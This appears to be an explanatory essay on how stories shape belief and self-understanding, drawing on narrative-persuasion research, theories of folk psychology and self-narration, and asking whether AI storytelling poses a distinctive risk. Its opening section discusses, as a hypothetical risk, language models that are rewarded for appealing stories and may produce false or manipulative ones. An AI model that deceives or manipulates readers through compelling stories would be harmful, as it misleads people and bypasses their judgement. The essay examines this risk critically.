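# How stories shape human belief, and the risks of AI that tells compelling ones

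## The argument from human storytelling to AI risk

Narrative persuasion occurs when a story changes people's beliefs, attitudes or intentions about the real world. For example, a parent may decide to vaccinate after reading about a child with measles, or a viewer may come away from a hospital drama with a new idea of how often resuscitation works. Researchers in psychology, communication and public health study this effect, mostly with human-written stories. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now write stories on request for any reader at very little cost, and several writers see a danger in this.

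The historian Harari makes the best-known version of this argument in *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*. He argues that money, rights and religions rest on stories people tell each other, so a machine that tells stories better than the average person could reshape culture. The literary scholar Elkins (2026) has a narrower worry in *The AI-Fiction Paradox*, that mastery of moving fiction would give AI systems "a potent vehicle for human manipulation at scale". Some of the people building story-writing systems share these concerns, and *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), a paper on training models to retell stories, lists deceptive generation, automated disinformation and rhetorical manipulation among the risks of its own field. These warnings combine claims about human minds, stories and machines, and each kind needs its own evidence.

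### What counts as a story

A story is an account of causally linked events in which characters act for reasons. In *Stories in Action*, Walsh, Vaida and colleagues (2023) give a nearly minimal example, in which John is out of milk, so he goes to the store to get some. This fits the definition, but they admit that it barely resembles a story. It becomes more like one if John looks up from the oat and almond milk, sees terror on the cashier's face and realises that he has walked into a robbery, because the reader now has something to wonder about. Walsh and colleagues therefore treat being a story as a matter of degree.

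Storytellers often leave readers to supply the causal link. In *Actual Minds, Possible Worlds*, the psychologist Bruner (1986) gives the example "The king died, and then the queen died", which leads readers to look for grief, suicide or foul play. A logician's "if x, then y" has to hold generally, but the story needs only a likely connection between two particular events. Bruner concluded that arguments convince people of their truth, whereas stories convince people of their lifelikeness, so a story can be good even if it is false.

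The contrast is easiest to see when a single claim, such as "vaccination protects children against measles", is written in several forms. The people and numbers in these versions are imaginary.

| Form | The claim in that form |
|---|---|
| Story | Ana put off her son's measles vaccination because a neighbour had frightened her about side effects. In March he caught measles from a cousin and spent nine days in hospital. Ana had his sister vaccinated the week he came home. |
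| Argument | The vaccine makes most children immune to measles. Immune children do not catch it from their classmates. So a vaccinated child is safer than an unvaccinated one. |
| Statistic | In one outbreak, 60 of every 1,000 unvaccinated children fell ill, against 2 of every 1,000 vaccinated children. |
| Bare anecdote | My neighbour's boy wasn't vaccinated, and he got measles. |
| Slogan | Love them? Vaccinate them. |

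The bare anecdote reports one case without giving anyone's reasons, and the slogan gives no grounds at all. A sceptic can deny a premise of the argument or count the cases behind the statistic again, but Ana's story, which may be entirely true of Ana, has no general premise to deny. A story about a boy who fell ill the day after his injection would be just as well formed and would have the opposite lesson.

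Researchers define "story" differently. *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling* counts jokes and anecdotes as stories. Dahlstrom, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2017), in *Operational and Conceptual Trends in Narrative Persuasion Research*, cite definitions that range from a structured account of connected events to a "personal testimonial", which may be only an opinion. Polletta and Redman (2020), in *When do stories change our minds?*, use "story" and "narrative" interchangeably but distinguish both from the exemplar, an ordinary person in a news item who may contribute only a vivid quote.

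The choice of comparison matters at least as much as the definition. In *What works best*, de Wit, Das and Vet gave men at risk of hepatitis B either a personal account, prevalence figures, a bare assertion that their risk was increased, or no information about risk. This experiment can show whether a story works better than statistics or only better than no information. Many studies include only one of those comparisons, and Dahlstrom and colleagues suggest this is one reason reviews of the field disagree.

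A story and a factual text can differ in more than form, even when the comparison looks fair. In one set of vaccine experiments, summarised by The Communication Initiative, the researchers turned a factual text into a narrative by replacing material such as official recommendations with a mother weighing her options. The two versions therefore differed in their sources of authority as well as in their style of writing.

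### What a story can change, and by how much

A belief is something a person takes to be true, for example that measles can put a healthy child in hospital. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation, such as a father's dislike of the idea of vaccinating babies. An intention is a plan to act, and behaviour is what the person then does, such as turning up at the clinic. One of these can change without the others. A reader of Ana's story might book an appointment without changing her belief about how often measles turns serious. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, accordingly coded all four as separate outcomes when they pooled experiments on stories.

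Beliefs also vary in strength. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) distinguishes a belief switch, in which someone reverses their stance, from a belief shift, a change in how strongly they hold it. A parent who goes from 80% to 60% sure that a vaccine is dangerous has undergone a belief shift but not a switch, and a yes-or-no survey question would not detect the change.

Experimenters usually express the size of a change in one of two ways. The effect size d is the difference between two group averages, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average. Suppose one group of parents reads Ana's story, another reads a leaflet, and everyone then rates their intention to vaccinate from 0 to 100. The story group averages 64, the leaflet group 60, and the standard deviation is 20:

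d = (64 − 60) / 20 = 0.2

By convention this is a small effect. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average story reader scores higher than about 58% of the leaflet readers, compared with 50% if there were no effect. With a standard deviation of 10, the same four-point difference would give d = 0.4.

Studies of AI persuasion more often report a percentage-point shift, the change in average agreement with a statement on a 0 to 100 scale, compared with a control group. If people who talked to a chatbot rate their agreement that the measles vaccine is safe at 62 on average, and the control group averages 55, the shift is 7 points. Everyone may have moved by 7 points, or one person in ten by 70, so the shift does not show that 7% of people changed their minds. Comparing a shift in points with a d requires knowing the standard deviation of the answers. If it is 25, a 7-point shift equals d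 = 0.28.

### Compelling stories and persuasive stories

A compelling story is one that people rate highly, keep reading or choose over others, while a persuasive story changes what they believe, feel or intend about the real world. A story can be one without being the other. A thriller about a poisoner can keep someone reading all night without teaching them anything about poison that they would act on. Walsh and colleagues imagine a story about Hannah, who wants to start a dog-walking business, finds the registration form daunting, fills it in and gets her company. Few people would read that for pleasure, but it could change what a reader believes about registering a company.

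There is a theoretical reason to expect some connection between absorption and persuasion. Many researchers think transportation, or absorption in a story, leaves readers less inclined to raise objections. But a reader can be absorbed and still reject the moral, or take away one the writer never intended. Polletta and Redman point out that few stories state their lesson. The audience has to work it out, and people with different assumptions may arrive at different lessons.

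So how engaging a story is and how much it persuades need to be measured separately. In *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?*, Freeman, Tanase and colleagues (2024) asked participants to decide whether to license a fictional drug. Some read the facts as a bulleted list, and others read the same facts in a story about a journalist seeking answers for a sick friend. The researchers measured how engaging people found each text separately from which way it moved their decision, because they hoped to write a story that engaged readers without persuading them.

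Definitions of persuasion also differ on whether it must be intentional. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) uses a common definition that requires persuasion to be deliberate. Freeman and colleagues note that more recent work looks at process and outcome instead, so a text can persuade even if its writer didn't mean it to. The second approach is more useful for AI, because a model's stories may change customers' beliefs even if the company only wants to entertain them.

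### How developers train a model to write stories people like

A language model is an AI system that learns to produce text by training on large amounts of it. Developers first train the model to predict each next word in that text, and it learns the patterns of language, including those of plots. The training text includes novels. Elkins describes how Meta trained its Llama models on collections of books that included roughly 60,000 works of fiction.

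Post-training then shapes how the model responds to requests. A common method uses a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people will rate an output. The developer shows people pairs of stories, asks which they prefer, and trains the reward model on the answers. The developer can then adjust the language model until the reward model scores its stories higher, or have it write twenty stories and keep the one with the highest score.

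Readers might compare two versions of Ana's story, one in which her son recovers from measles after a miserable week and one in which he nearly dies because a doctor ignores her. If they prefer the second, the reward model learns to favour stories like it. No step in the procedure checks either version against the usual course of measles. A developer could add such a check, for instance by penalising false medical claims, so the gap between appeal and accuracy depends on what the developer chooses to reward.

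### The six claims

Harari, Elkins and others each supply parts of an argument that runs as follows:

1. People understand each other through stories.
2. People understand themselves through stories.
3. Stories change beliefs in ways that arguments do not.
4. AI can write such stories.
5. Training a model to tell compelling stories is not training it to tell true ones.
6. Such systems therefore pose a distinctive risk.

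The first two claims are about thought, and the third is about messages. *(Escaping) the paradox of scientific storytelling* makes the same distinction, between storytelling as a format for communication and as a way of weighing information. Evidence about understanding others could come from philosophy, studies of how children learn to explain what people do, and comparisons between cultures. Someone who explained other people's actions well but could not follow a story would count against the claim. For self-understanding, the most informative cases are experiments in which the experimenter knows why a person made a choice and can compare the real cause with the person's own account. People who manage well without thinking of their lives as stories would be evidence against the claim about self-understanding.

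Both claims come in stronger and weaker versions. Walsh and colleagues think highly of stories but reject the view that all thinking is narrative, since people also think about shapes, logical relations and physical laws. The weaker versions are too hard to refute. Nearly any explanation of an action mentions a want and an event, as the one about John's trip for milk does. If that is enough to make a story, then people understand each other through stories almost by definition, and we can't conclude anything about novels or dramas from that fact.

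It also doesn't follow that stories persuade. Polletta and Redman complain that storytelling consultants usually support their product with little more than the remark that humans are "storytelling animals". A species that lives among stories might equally have become good at doubting them. The third claim needs its own evidence, ideally from field trials and from experiments that randomly assign people to a story or to an argument with the same facts. It would count against the claim if stories and arguments persuaded people equally well, through the same process and for the same length of time. The words "in ways that arguments do not" also allow for the possibility that stories shift beliefs no further on average but reach people who would have dismissed the argument.

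Whether AI can write such stories depends on whether "such" means compelling or persuasive. Blind ratings of human and AI fiction can show that a model's stories are compelling, but only measurements of belief, with a comparison group, can show that they persuade. An article in Discover links AI's ability to craft compelling stories to the spread of misinformation, which requires evidence that the stories persuade. What AI can do may also change quickly. Elkins treats the placid tone of much AI fiction as an accidental safeguard that better models will remove. If that is right, an old model's failure is poor evidence about a new one.

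The claim about training has a weaker reading, that rewarding appeal leaves accuracy unchecked, and a stronger one, that it makes models more likely to produce falsehoods. A description of how a reward model works is nearly enough to establish the weaker reading. Formal models can show how a story that fits every known fact may still mislead. To find out whether rewarding appeal reduces accuracy in practice, researchers have to train models for appeal and measure the accuracy of their output. If accuracy held steady or improved, the stronger reading would be wrong, at least for that kind of training.

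The conclusion that AI storytelling poses a distinctive risk holds only if a model's stories influence people more than its arguments do. Otherwise, the danger comes from AI persuasion in general. AI's low cost, enormous reach and ability to tailor messages to individuals are all reasons for concern, but they apply to arguments too. Much of Harari's own case concerns chatbots that win people's affection or become their only adviser, and either could happen without a story. The most direct test would compare stories and arguments from the same model, along with stories by people. Whether the influence amounts to manipulation, which roughly means deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, is partly a philosophical question. Records of real use can reveal harms that experimenters would not be allowed to cause, but they seldom include a comparison group, so it is hard to know what people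 would have believed otherwise.

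## Theories that people understand each other through stories

People often explain odd behavior with a small story, such as "she left early because she had seen her ex-husband's car outside." On a weak reading, the claim that people understand each other through stories means that such stories are one useful way to explain what people do. On a strong reading, stories are the basis of social understanding, and people who had never heard one could not make sense of each other's reasons. Several psychologists and philosophers have defended something close to the strong reading.

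### Stories as a way of thinking and remembering

Bruner argued that people have two modes of thought, neither reducible to the other. In the logical mode, which he called paradigmatic, people sort things into categories, look for general causes and test them. In the narrative mode, they think about what particular people intend, what gets in their way and what happens next. A doctor uses the logical mode to ask which children are most at risk of measles, and the narrative mode to ask why one mother has missed three appointments.

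Bruner thought a story has to build two "landscapes" at once. The landscape of action contains the characters, their goals, their situation and their means. The landscape of consciousness contains what the characters think, feel, know and don't know. Bruner's example is Oedipus, who shares Jocasta's bed before and after he learns that she is his mother. The action is the same both times, but his knowledge makes it a different event. A reader has to keep track of what Oedipus knows to follow the plot.

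Bruner (1991), in *The Narrative Construction of Reality*, went further and argued that people organise their experience and memory of human events mainly as narrative. But he admitted great difficulty separating narrative as a way of thinking from narrative as a way of telling, and he thought it ultimately pointless to ask which is more basic, a question the strong reading needs to answer. His earlier book also counts against the strong reading, because it treats intention as a primitive concept that people recognise at once, without sophisticated interpretation, and defines narrative as being about what happens to intentions. If he was right, people must understand something about minds before they can understand stories.

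In *Knowledge and Memory* (1995), the artificial intelligence researcher Roger Schank and the social psychologist Robert Abelson proposed the boldest of these theories, that virtually all human knowledge consists of stories about past experiences, together with the means of storing and finding them. In their account, people understand a new event by finding an old story that resembles it. Each stored story has labels, such as a place, a dilemma or a decision, and a story with more labels is easier to find.

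Schank and Abelson illustrated their theory by asking a graduate seminar why Swale, a champion racehorse, had died suddenly at age three. The students suggested murder plots, drug overdoses and stress, and one compared the horse to Janis Joplin, too rich too young. Schank and Abelson concluded that the students were adapting stories they already knew. The Joplin answer fits that conclusion well, but a student could give the other answers just from knowing that drugs and stress can kill, without recalling any story. The exercise could not show which the students had done.

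Plain facts are a problem for this theory. Schank and Abelson replied that "I was born in New York" is a shortened story, and that someone who has worked at Stanford can work out from memories of being there that it is in California. They accepted that people can memorise facts but regarded this as rote learning with little bearing on everyday memory. These replies make the theory very hard to refute, because any fact a person knows counts as either a shortened story or an unimportant exception.

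Schank and Abelson's theory also relies on scripts, which are sets of expectations about familiar situations. A customer with a restaurant script doesn't need to work out why the waitress brings the food. Because a script covers what generally happens in restaurants, without particular people or events, it is not a story in the sense used here. Yet scripts seem to handle a good deal of ordinary social life. Schank and Abelson warned that they were probably overstating their case and that no decisive evidence existed on either side. In the same volume, *Knowledge and memory* (1995), the psychologist William Brewer called their claim "certainly wrong" in the title of his chapter.

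### Three explanations of an early exit

A narrower theory concerns what philosophers call folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining actions by beliefs and desires. Suppose Nadia sees her colleague Tom leave a party after ten minutes. She decides that he thought the host had insulted him and didn't want to be insulted again. There are three main accounts of how she arrives at this explanation.

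According to theory-theory, Nadia applies a theory of minds, most of which she could not put into words. It consists of principles that connect perceptions, beliefs, desires and actions, much as a physical theory connects forces and motion. Her principles include that people generally believe what they hear said to their face, that a joke about a painful subject can feel like an insult, and that people avoid those who insult them. She heard the host joke about Tom's divorce, so she infers that Tom felt insulted and wanted to avoid the host. Some supporters think children inherit much of this theory, while others think they construct it from evidence, as scientists do.

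According to simulation theory, Nadia uses her own mind as a model of Tom's. She imagines being recently divorced and hearing that joke, notices that she would want to go home, and attributes the same wish to him. She doesn't need a general principle about insulted people because she relies on her own reactions. She will misjudge Tom if he is less sensitive than she is.

The philosopher Daniel Hutto rejects both accounts. In *The Narrative Practice Hypothesis*, he argues that Nadia learned as a child, from stories about people who act for reasons, how a belief and a desire together lead to an action. She also learned from those stories that character and history matter, so she considers that Tom walked out of a meeting last year after a much milder joke. Hutto doesn't expect her guess to be very reliable. He thinks the best way to find out why Tom left is to ask him, since the reason may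 be unrelated to the joke, such as a call from the babysitter.

Hutto argues that children learn from stories how beliefs and desires combine to explain what people do. By about two, children understand that different people want different things, and they later come to understand beliefs, but they still don't grasp how the two work together. Little Red Riding Hood walks through the woods because she wants her grandmother to feel better and believes that a basket of treats will help, and neither the desire nor the belief explains the walk alone. An adult reading the story aloud will often stop to ask why she is going, and then correct or extend the child's answer. After many such stories, the child has learned the pattern without anyone stating a rule.

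He also argues that both rival theories assume people know how beliefs and desires combine without explaining how they learned it, and that both neglect the skill of adjusting for a particular person's character and circumstances. The second criticism is stronger, because a theory-theorist can answer the first by saying that children work out the principles from watching people, which is no more mysterious than working them out from stories.

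### What children understand before stories

Babies seem to see causes and goals in movement before they can follow a plot. Bruner describes experiments in which the psychologist Alan Leslie showed six-month-olds films of one object striking another and setting it moving. After several such films, the babies were startled by one in which the timing or spacing no longer looked causal. Amanda Woodward's experiments in the 1990s tested whether babies also see goals in what people do. Babies of about six months watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys. After the toys swapped places, the babies looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy than when it reached for the same toy in its new position, as if they had expected the person to want the same thing.

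Evidence that infants track beliefs is weaker. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when a person searched for a toy in its real location, although she had not seen it move there. Later attempts to reproduce such results have had mixed success. In the spoken version of the test that Hutto describes, a puppet called Maxi sees biscuits go into one cupboard and leaves the room. An experimenter moves them to another cupboard and asks the child where Maxi will think they are. Children usually pass at around four. Younger children tend to name the cupboard where the biscuits really are.

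These findings suggest that some social understanding comes before stories. The theories also have a circularity problem. Little Red Riding Hood believes that the wolf in the bed is her grandmother. To understand why she stays to talk, a child must already know that people can be mistaken, so the child didn't learn that from this story.

Hutto has a reasonable answer to both points. He accepts that children understand goals, desires and eventually beliefs without folk-psychological stories, but denies that this amounts to understanding reasons. He points out that the Maxi test measures only whether a child can attribute a false belief, and cites research in which five-year-olds failed to use simple knowledge of false beliefs to infer more about people's perspectives. Children also don't need to understand everything in a story to learn from it. The first picture books show objects, emotions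 and actions, and stories about more complicated motives come later, with an adult there to explain them.

This answer protects Hutto's theory by limiting its claim: stories teach children only how to assemble reasons from parts they already have. Hutto also thinks people explain actions by reasons much less often than philosophers suppose. He argues that most dealings with others depend on familiar roles and quick, practised responses, and that we look for reasons mainly when someone acts unexpectedly. So even the theory that gives stories the largest role does not make them the basis of social understanding in general.

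Hutto's broad use of "story" is also a problem. He includes gossip and casual conversation about why people did things, and he admits he has no precise data on how many stories children hear. If any remark that gives someone's reasons is a story, his hypothesis comes close to saying that children learn to give reasons by hearing people give them. That is plausible, but it would show little about the special power of stories.

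Research on parents suggests that much of the benefit does come from the talk. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* describes a study in which mothers' talk about thoughts and feelings during shared reading predicted how well their three- to seven-year-olds understood minds a year later. The children's earlier understanding did not predict how their mothers talked. *How Could Children's Storybooks Promote Empathy*, a review, also attributes the benefit to mothers' use of words such as "think" and "believe", even though the books themselves may contain plenty of them. Still, books seem to be good occasions for such talk because they give parent and child the same characters to discuss, and one meta-analysis found shared reading more effective than reminiscing together.

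In training experiments, the effects of stories are hard to separate from those of conversation. Wu, Liu and Lin (2021), in *Impact of Teacher's Mental State Talk on Young Children's Theory of Mind*, studied 56 children aged about three and a half. For 12 weeks, teachers of one group talked about mental states during storytelling, conversation and role play. Those children improved on tests of understanding minds, and a group that received no programme did not. The improvement could have come from any of the three activities, or from extra attention. A better test of Hutto's hypothesis would give two groups the same amount of talk about reasons, one through stories and the other through remarks about people in the room.

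Comparisons between cultures support the same view. *Narratives, culture, and folk psychology*, a 2016 article, concludes that cultures differ in how children come to understand false beliefs, and that these differences go along with differences in storytelling about minds. But storytelling does not seem to be the main cause. The article attributes the differences in understanding mainly to new concepts and words for mental states, and favours theory-theory as the explanation. It favours Hutto's account for ambiguous everyday cases, such as those where Nadia needs help with Tom.

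Hutto describes autistic people who used observation to work out explicit rules about what other people think, then memorised them. He argues that their continuing difficulty in social situations shows that rules leave out something stories normally provide. But autistic people differ from others in many ways besides how they learn from stories, so the comparison cannot show that a lack of stories caused the difficulty.

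### Whether reading fiction improves mind-reading

If stories train people to understand minds, reading more stories might help adults too. In 2013 the psychologists David Kidd and Emanuele Castano published five experiments, each with 69 to 356 participants, in which a single short reading appeared to help. People who had read literary fiction did better on tests of understanding others than people who had read popular fiction, nonfiction or nothing. The best-known of these tests was the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which participants see a photograph of a person's eyes and choose the word that best describes the person's mental state.

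Other researchers had trouble repeating the result. In 2016, Panero and colleagues published a much larger replication that found no advantage for literary fiction. Kidd and Castano replied that it had not followed their methods closely enough. *Empathy and perspective-taking in literary fiction* (Chang, 2026) lists two more replication efforts. One, with samples of 478, 381 and 432, found small and inconsistent effects. The other, a Dutch study with 160 participants, found no reliable improvement.

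The most thorough summary is *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction* by Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2024). They registered their plan in advance, searched for unpublished work, and pooled 70 experiments in which 5,640 people read fiction and 5,532 did something else. Their measure, g, is the effect size d corrected for small samples.

| Source | Comparison or outcome | Effect (g) |
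|---|---|---|
| Wimmer and colleagues | Fiction against all other conditions, all outcomes | 0.14 |
| Wimmer and colleagues | Fiction against reading nothing | 0.23 |
| Wimmer and colleagues | Fiction against nonfiction | 0.10 |
| Wimmer and colleagues | Understanding mental states | 0.15 |
| Chang | Understanding mental states, experiments only | 0.27 |

The comparison with nonfiction is the most informative, because both groups read something. An effect of 0.10 means that the average fiction reader scores higher than about 54% of nonfiction readers. Chang's estimate is newer and larger but less reliable, because it comes from a review that covered only journal articles, pooled 12 studies of all kinds and had no registered plan. Chang also observes that weak and null results tend to come from recent large or preregistered replications.

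Even the small effect may not be a gain in skill. Wimmer and colleagues reasoned that if reading works by practice, longer texts should help more, but they found no reliable sign of that in texts ranging from 273 to about 350,000 words. A story may instead put people in the frame of mind to think about characters, which helps on a test a few minutes later. People who have read a lot of fiction over their lives score slightly higher on tests of social and other abilities, with an average correlation of 0.16 across 114 studies. But the link was strongest for verbal ability, and people who are good with words may read more in the first place. *The impact of fiction reading* (2023), a study with a modest sample, found no association between lifetime fiction reading and social outcomes.

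None of this refutes Hutto, because the adults in these experiments have spent decades hearing why people act as they do. One more short story might add nothing, even if stories were essential at age four. But the experiments weaken the popular idea that reading novels makes people noticeably better at understanding others.

### Storytelling and cooperation among the Agta

Every known society tells stories, so storytelling may have an evolutionary explanation. It might have spread because listeners could learn about dangers and rivals without meeting them, or because shared stories helped groups cooperate. It might also be a by-product of an interest in other people that evolved for different reasons. Storytelling would be an adaptation only in the first two cases, and either could be true even if stories are not the basis of how people understand each other's minds.

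The best evidence on cooperation comes from *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling* (Smith et al., 2017), a study of the Agta, a hunter-gatherer people in the Philippines. Many Agta stories are about cooperation and equality. In one, the sun and the moon fight over who should light the sky, prove equally strong and agree to take turns. The researchers asked people in 18 camps to name the best storytellers, then had them play a game in which each player chose how much rice to keep and how much to give to campmates. Players in camps with a larger share of skilled storytellers gave away more. Skilled storytellers were also more popular as campmates and had more living children.

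That pattern could arise because stories spread norms of sharing, because good storytellers prefer to live in generous camps, or because camps with settled friendships produce both more storytelling and more sharing. Campmates may also have rated people they liked as better storytellers. With only 18 camps, a few unusual ones could affect the result a good deal. An experiment that introduced new stories to randomly chosen camps could separate these explanations. But it would test only whether stories encourage people to share, and people can learn to share without getting better at working out what others think.

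Hutto's own evolutionary suggestion is more directly about minds. He imagines early speakers explaining their plans aloud and listeners basing their idea of what a reason is on these explanations. He calls this a myth and does not claim that it happened.

### A tool for difficult cases

The strong reading is inconsistent with this evidence. Infants respond to goals before they can follow a plot, people rely on roles and habits in much of daily life, and children need some grasp of other minds to follow a story at all. The evidence better supports the view that stories are an important tool. They let an adult and a child discuss the reasons of someone who isn't there, and they keep together the details of character and history that a general principle leaves out. People probably also use theories and simulations, and Nadia could use all three to understand Tom.

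Explaining behaviour through stories is most useful when the behaviour is puzzling, and least reliable when we cannot ask the person about it. Nadia can phone Tom, but to understand a foreign president, a stranger in the news or a dead grandfather, she depends on other people's accounts. She may have to judge these largely by how plausible they sound, and a language model can write a plausible account of anyone's reasons, whether or not it is true.

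## Self-narration and how outsiders can alter it

People also explain themselves with stories. Suppose Maya fails her first chemistry exam at university. She might tell herself that she was never a scientist and only chose the subject to please her father, or that she always starts badly and catches up later. Both stories could fit everything she remembers, but they could lead her to different decisions about next term. Someone who could change which story she believes might therefore change what she decides.

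Writers on self-narration make three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that people narrate their lives. The second is that the self consists in such a narrative, so someone with a different story would in some sense be a different person. The third is that people ought to see their lives as stories in order to live well. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. *Against Narrativity*, by the philosopher Galen Strawson, points out that Sartre believed people constantly turn their lives into stories but considered this a defect.

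### The self as a story

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1992), in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, compares the self to a chair's centre of gravity. Physicists use this point to predict when the chair will tip over, but the point has no mass or colour, and nobody could find it by taking the chair apart. Dennett thinks the self is the same kind of abstraction. We make sense of what a person does by supposing that all of it belongs to one character, and the self is that character. In *Artifactual selves* (2016), Dennett adds that the self is therefore no illusion, but an abstraction like a dollar or a poem.

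One objection is that a story needs a teller, so a self must exist before the story does. Dennett answers with a thought experiment about a mindless machine that prints the life story of a character called Gilbert. Its designers then give it wheels and a camera, and the story begins to follow what happens to the machine. If someone hits the machine with a baseball bat, Gilbert is soon hit in the story too. When someone shuts it in a closet, it calls for help, and the person who opens the door gets a thank-you note from Gilbert. So a process that contains no self can produce a character. But this doesn't show that human selves arise in the same way, and many people will feel that Gilbert lacks something essential. Rea (2022), in *The Metaphysics of the Narrative Self*, insists that a theory of persons must have room for something that undergoes the experiences.

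Dennett's view also implies that some facts about a person are unsettled until someone asks. He imagines readers writing to John Updike with questions about the youth of his character Rabbit Angstrom. Updike would have to invent the answers by writing another novel, which would make Rabbit a more definite character. Maya may likewise have had no definite reason for choosing chemistry until her tutor asked her for one.

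In an interview with Marshall, *The constitution of selves, Locke and the person led view*, the philosopher Marya Schechtman observes that an amnesiac who asks "Who am I?" wants to know which person she is, while a confused adolescent who asks it wants to know what she values and where she fits in. Schechtman's "narrative self-constitution view", from her 1996 book *The Constitution of Selves*, holds that people become agents who can answer for their past and plan their future by understanding their lives as continuing stories.

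She explains in niin & näin's *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative* that most of this understanding is implicit. When she answers the interviewer's questions, she is aware of being a philosopher at a certain stage of her career, but she doesn't recite her biography to herself. She has also narrowed the theory so that only the "moral self", which can bear responsibility, requires a self-narrative. Babies and people with dementia are persons without one.

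On Schechtman's view, a person can't become someone else just by making up a new past, because her story has to fit basic facts such as where she was born and whether she has children. According to Schechtman in *Morality is nothing but a story we tell ourselves*, it must also make sense to the people around her. Both requirements guard against fantasy, but they also give other people some power over the story. Plantikow (2008), in *Surviving Personal Identity Theory*, objects that facts need interpreting, and that by treating reality as self-evident Schechtman excludes many people with psychiatric disabilities from full personhood. If a patient and her family disagree about what happened, someone has to decide whose version counts as the facts.

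The psychologist Dan McAdams developed the main empirical version of these ideas from the 1980s onwards. In his life-story model, identity is a story, with scenes, characters and themes, that connects the past people remember with the future they expect. People begin to put it together in late adolescence. He regards this story as a layer of personality on top of a person's goals, values, and traits such as extraversion. His interviewers ask people to divide their lives into chapters and describe a high point, a low point and a turning point. Researchers then look for patterns such as the redemption sequence, in which something bad leads to something good.

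People who tell more redemption sequences tend to report greater well-being, but happy people may find it easier to see the good in bad events. A 2012 study by the psychologist Jonathan Adler gives some evidence about whether people's stories or their well-being change first. He followed 47 psychotherapy clients who wrote about their treatment before it started and between sessions. Over time, they increasingly described themselves as in charge of their lives, and this change tended to come before their mental health improved. With no comparison group, though, Adler couldn't rule out that something else in the therapy caused both.

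McAdams's interviews are also limited because the interviewer asks people to describe their lives in chapters. The answers show that most people can tell their lives as stories when asked, but not that they think of their lives that way day to day.

### People who don't see their lives as stories

Strawson denies that everyone understands their life as a story. Battersby (2006) writes in *Narrativity, Self, and Self-Representation* that this narrative view had become "virtually the standard view" by the time Strawson wrote. Strawson begins from a difference in how people experience time. People he calls Diachronic naturally feel that their present self existed in the distant past and will exist in the distant future. People he calls Episodic don't feel this, although they know they are the same human being throughout.

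He counts himself among the Episodics. He remembers falling out of a boat and seeing the water rush toward him, but doesn't feel that it happened to the self who is now remembering it. He also doesn't see his life as a narrative and has little interest in what he has made of it. A Diachronic person doesn't have to see their life as a story either, since people can feel they are the same self they were as children without finding a plot in the years between.

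Strawson relies on his own experience and on writers such as Montaigne and Virginia Woolf, so he cannot say how common Episodic people are. But a few healthy exceptions are enough to disprove the claim that all normal people live their lives as stories. Hyvärinen, in *'Against Narrativity' Reconsidered*, recognises himself in the description of an Episodic person and agrees that many claims about narrative identity go too far.

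The ethical claim is harder to settle by example. Strawson points out that Montaigne had a terrible memory but was famous for his friendship with Étienne de La Boétie. He also thinks that self-narration usually does harm, because each retelling smooths and alters the past, so the people who narrate themselves most end up furthest from the truth. He cites neuroscience suggesting that every act of recall alters a memory, but one of the papers studied fear memories in rats, which is very different from someone telling her friends about her week. His own example of John Dean is more reassuring. Tapes of Dean's conversations with President Nixon showed that his testimony to the Watergate hearings was often wrong about who said what, but largely right about where each person stood.

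Defenders of the narrative view usually reply that even if Strawson tells himself no life story, his experience still depends on an implicit one, an unspoken sense of where he has come from and where he is going. *Towards a constitutive account of implicit narrativity* (2016) describes the dilemma this reply is meant to escape. If a self-narrative must be a full story that people can put into words, the theory unfairly excludes those who have none, but if almost any awareness of past and future is enough, the theory is trivial. Strawson makes the same complaint of triviality about people who call making coffee a narrative because the steps come in order. The paper concludes that the usual appeal to implicit stories fails, and proposes treating implicit stories as something that makes certain experiences possible.

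Other replies partly concede Strawson's point. Mackenzie (2010) uses a memoir of schizophrenia to separate identity from autonomy, so that a person might need some narrative unity to govern her own life even if she doesn't need it to have an identity. Lukić (2024) concludes that Strawson has limited the narrative view without offering a valid alternative. The narrative view also faces a difficulty unrelated to Episodic people. Camp observes in *Stories and Selves* that events in a story get their meaning from what they contribute to the ending. Maya's failed exam could be the start of a recovery or the first sign that she should have studied law, and she can't know which at nineteen.

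If Dennett is right, someone who changes Maya's story about herself also partly changes who she is. Schechtman would accept this only as far as the new story fits the facts, and Strawson would say that some people have hardly any life story to change. But even an Episodic person has to answer questions such as "why did you choose that one?", and most of the experiments are about such answers.

### Reasons people make up

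Confabulation is sincerely giving a false explanation of one's own behaviour or past. The most famous case comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain, to control severe epilepsy. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient a chicken claw that reached only his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snow scene that reached only his right. They asked him to point to related pictures, and his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. When they asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

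Gazzaniga concluded that everyone's left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", which makes up reasons for behaviour when it doesn't know the cause. Dennett agrees, and describes us all as novelists trying to make our behaviour fit a single good story. But the evidence for healthy people is indirect. Researchers have closely studied only a small number of split-brain patients, and surgery had deprived their speaking hemisphere of information it would normally have. Patients can also pass hints from one hemisphere to the other. Dennett describes some who felt a pencil with the left hand and pressed its point into the palm. Pain signals reach both hemispheres, so the speaking hemisphere then had a clue to what the object was.

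In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that ordinary people often do something similar. In one study, they laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked passers-by which was the best. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe the causes of their choices and explain them with common-sense theories instead. If so, Maya explains her own behaviour in much the same way that Nadia explained why Tom left the party early, and she may be no more accurate.

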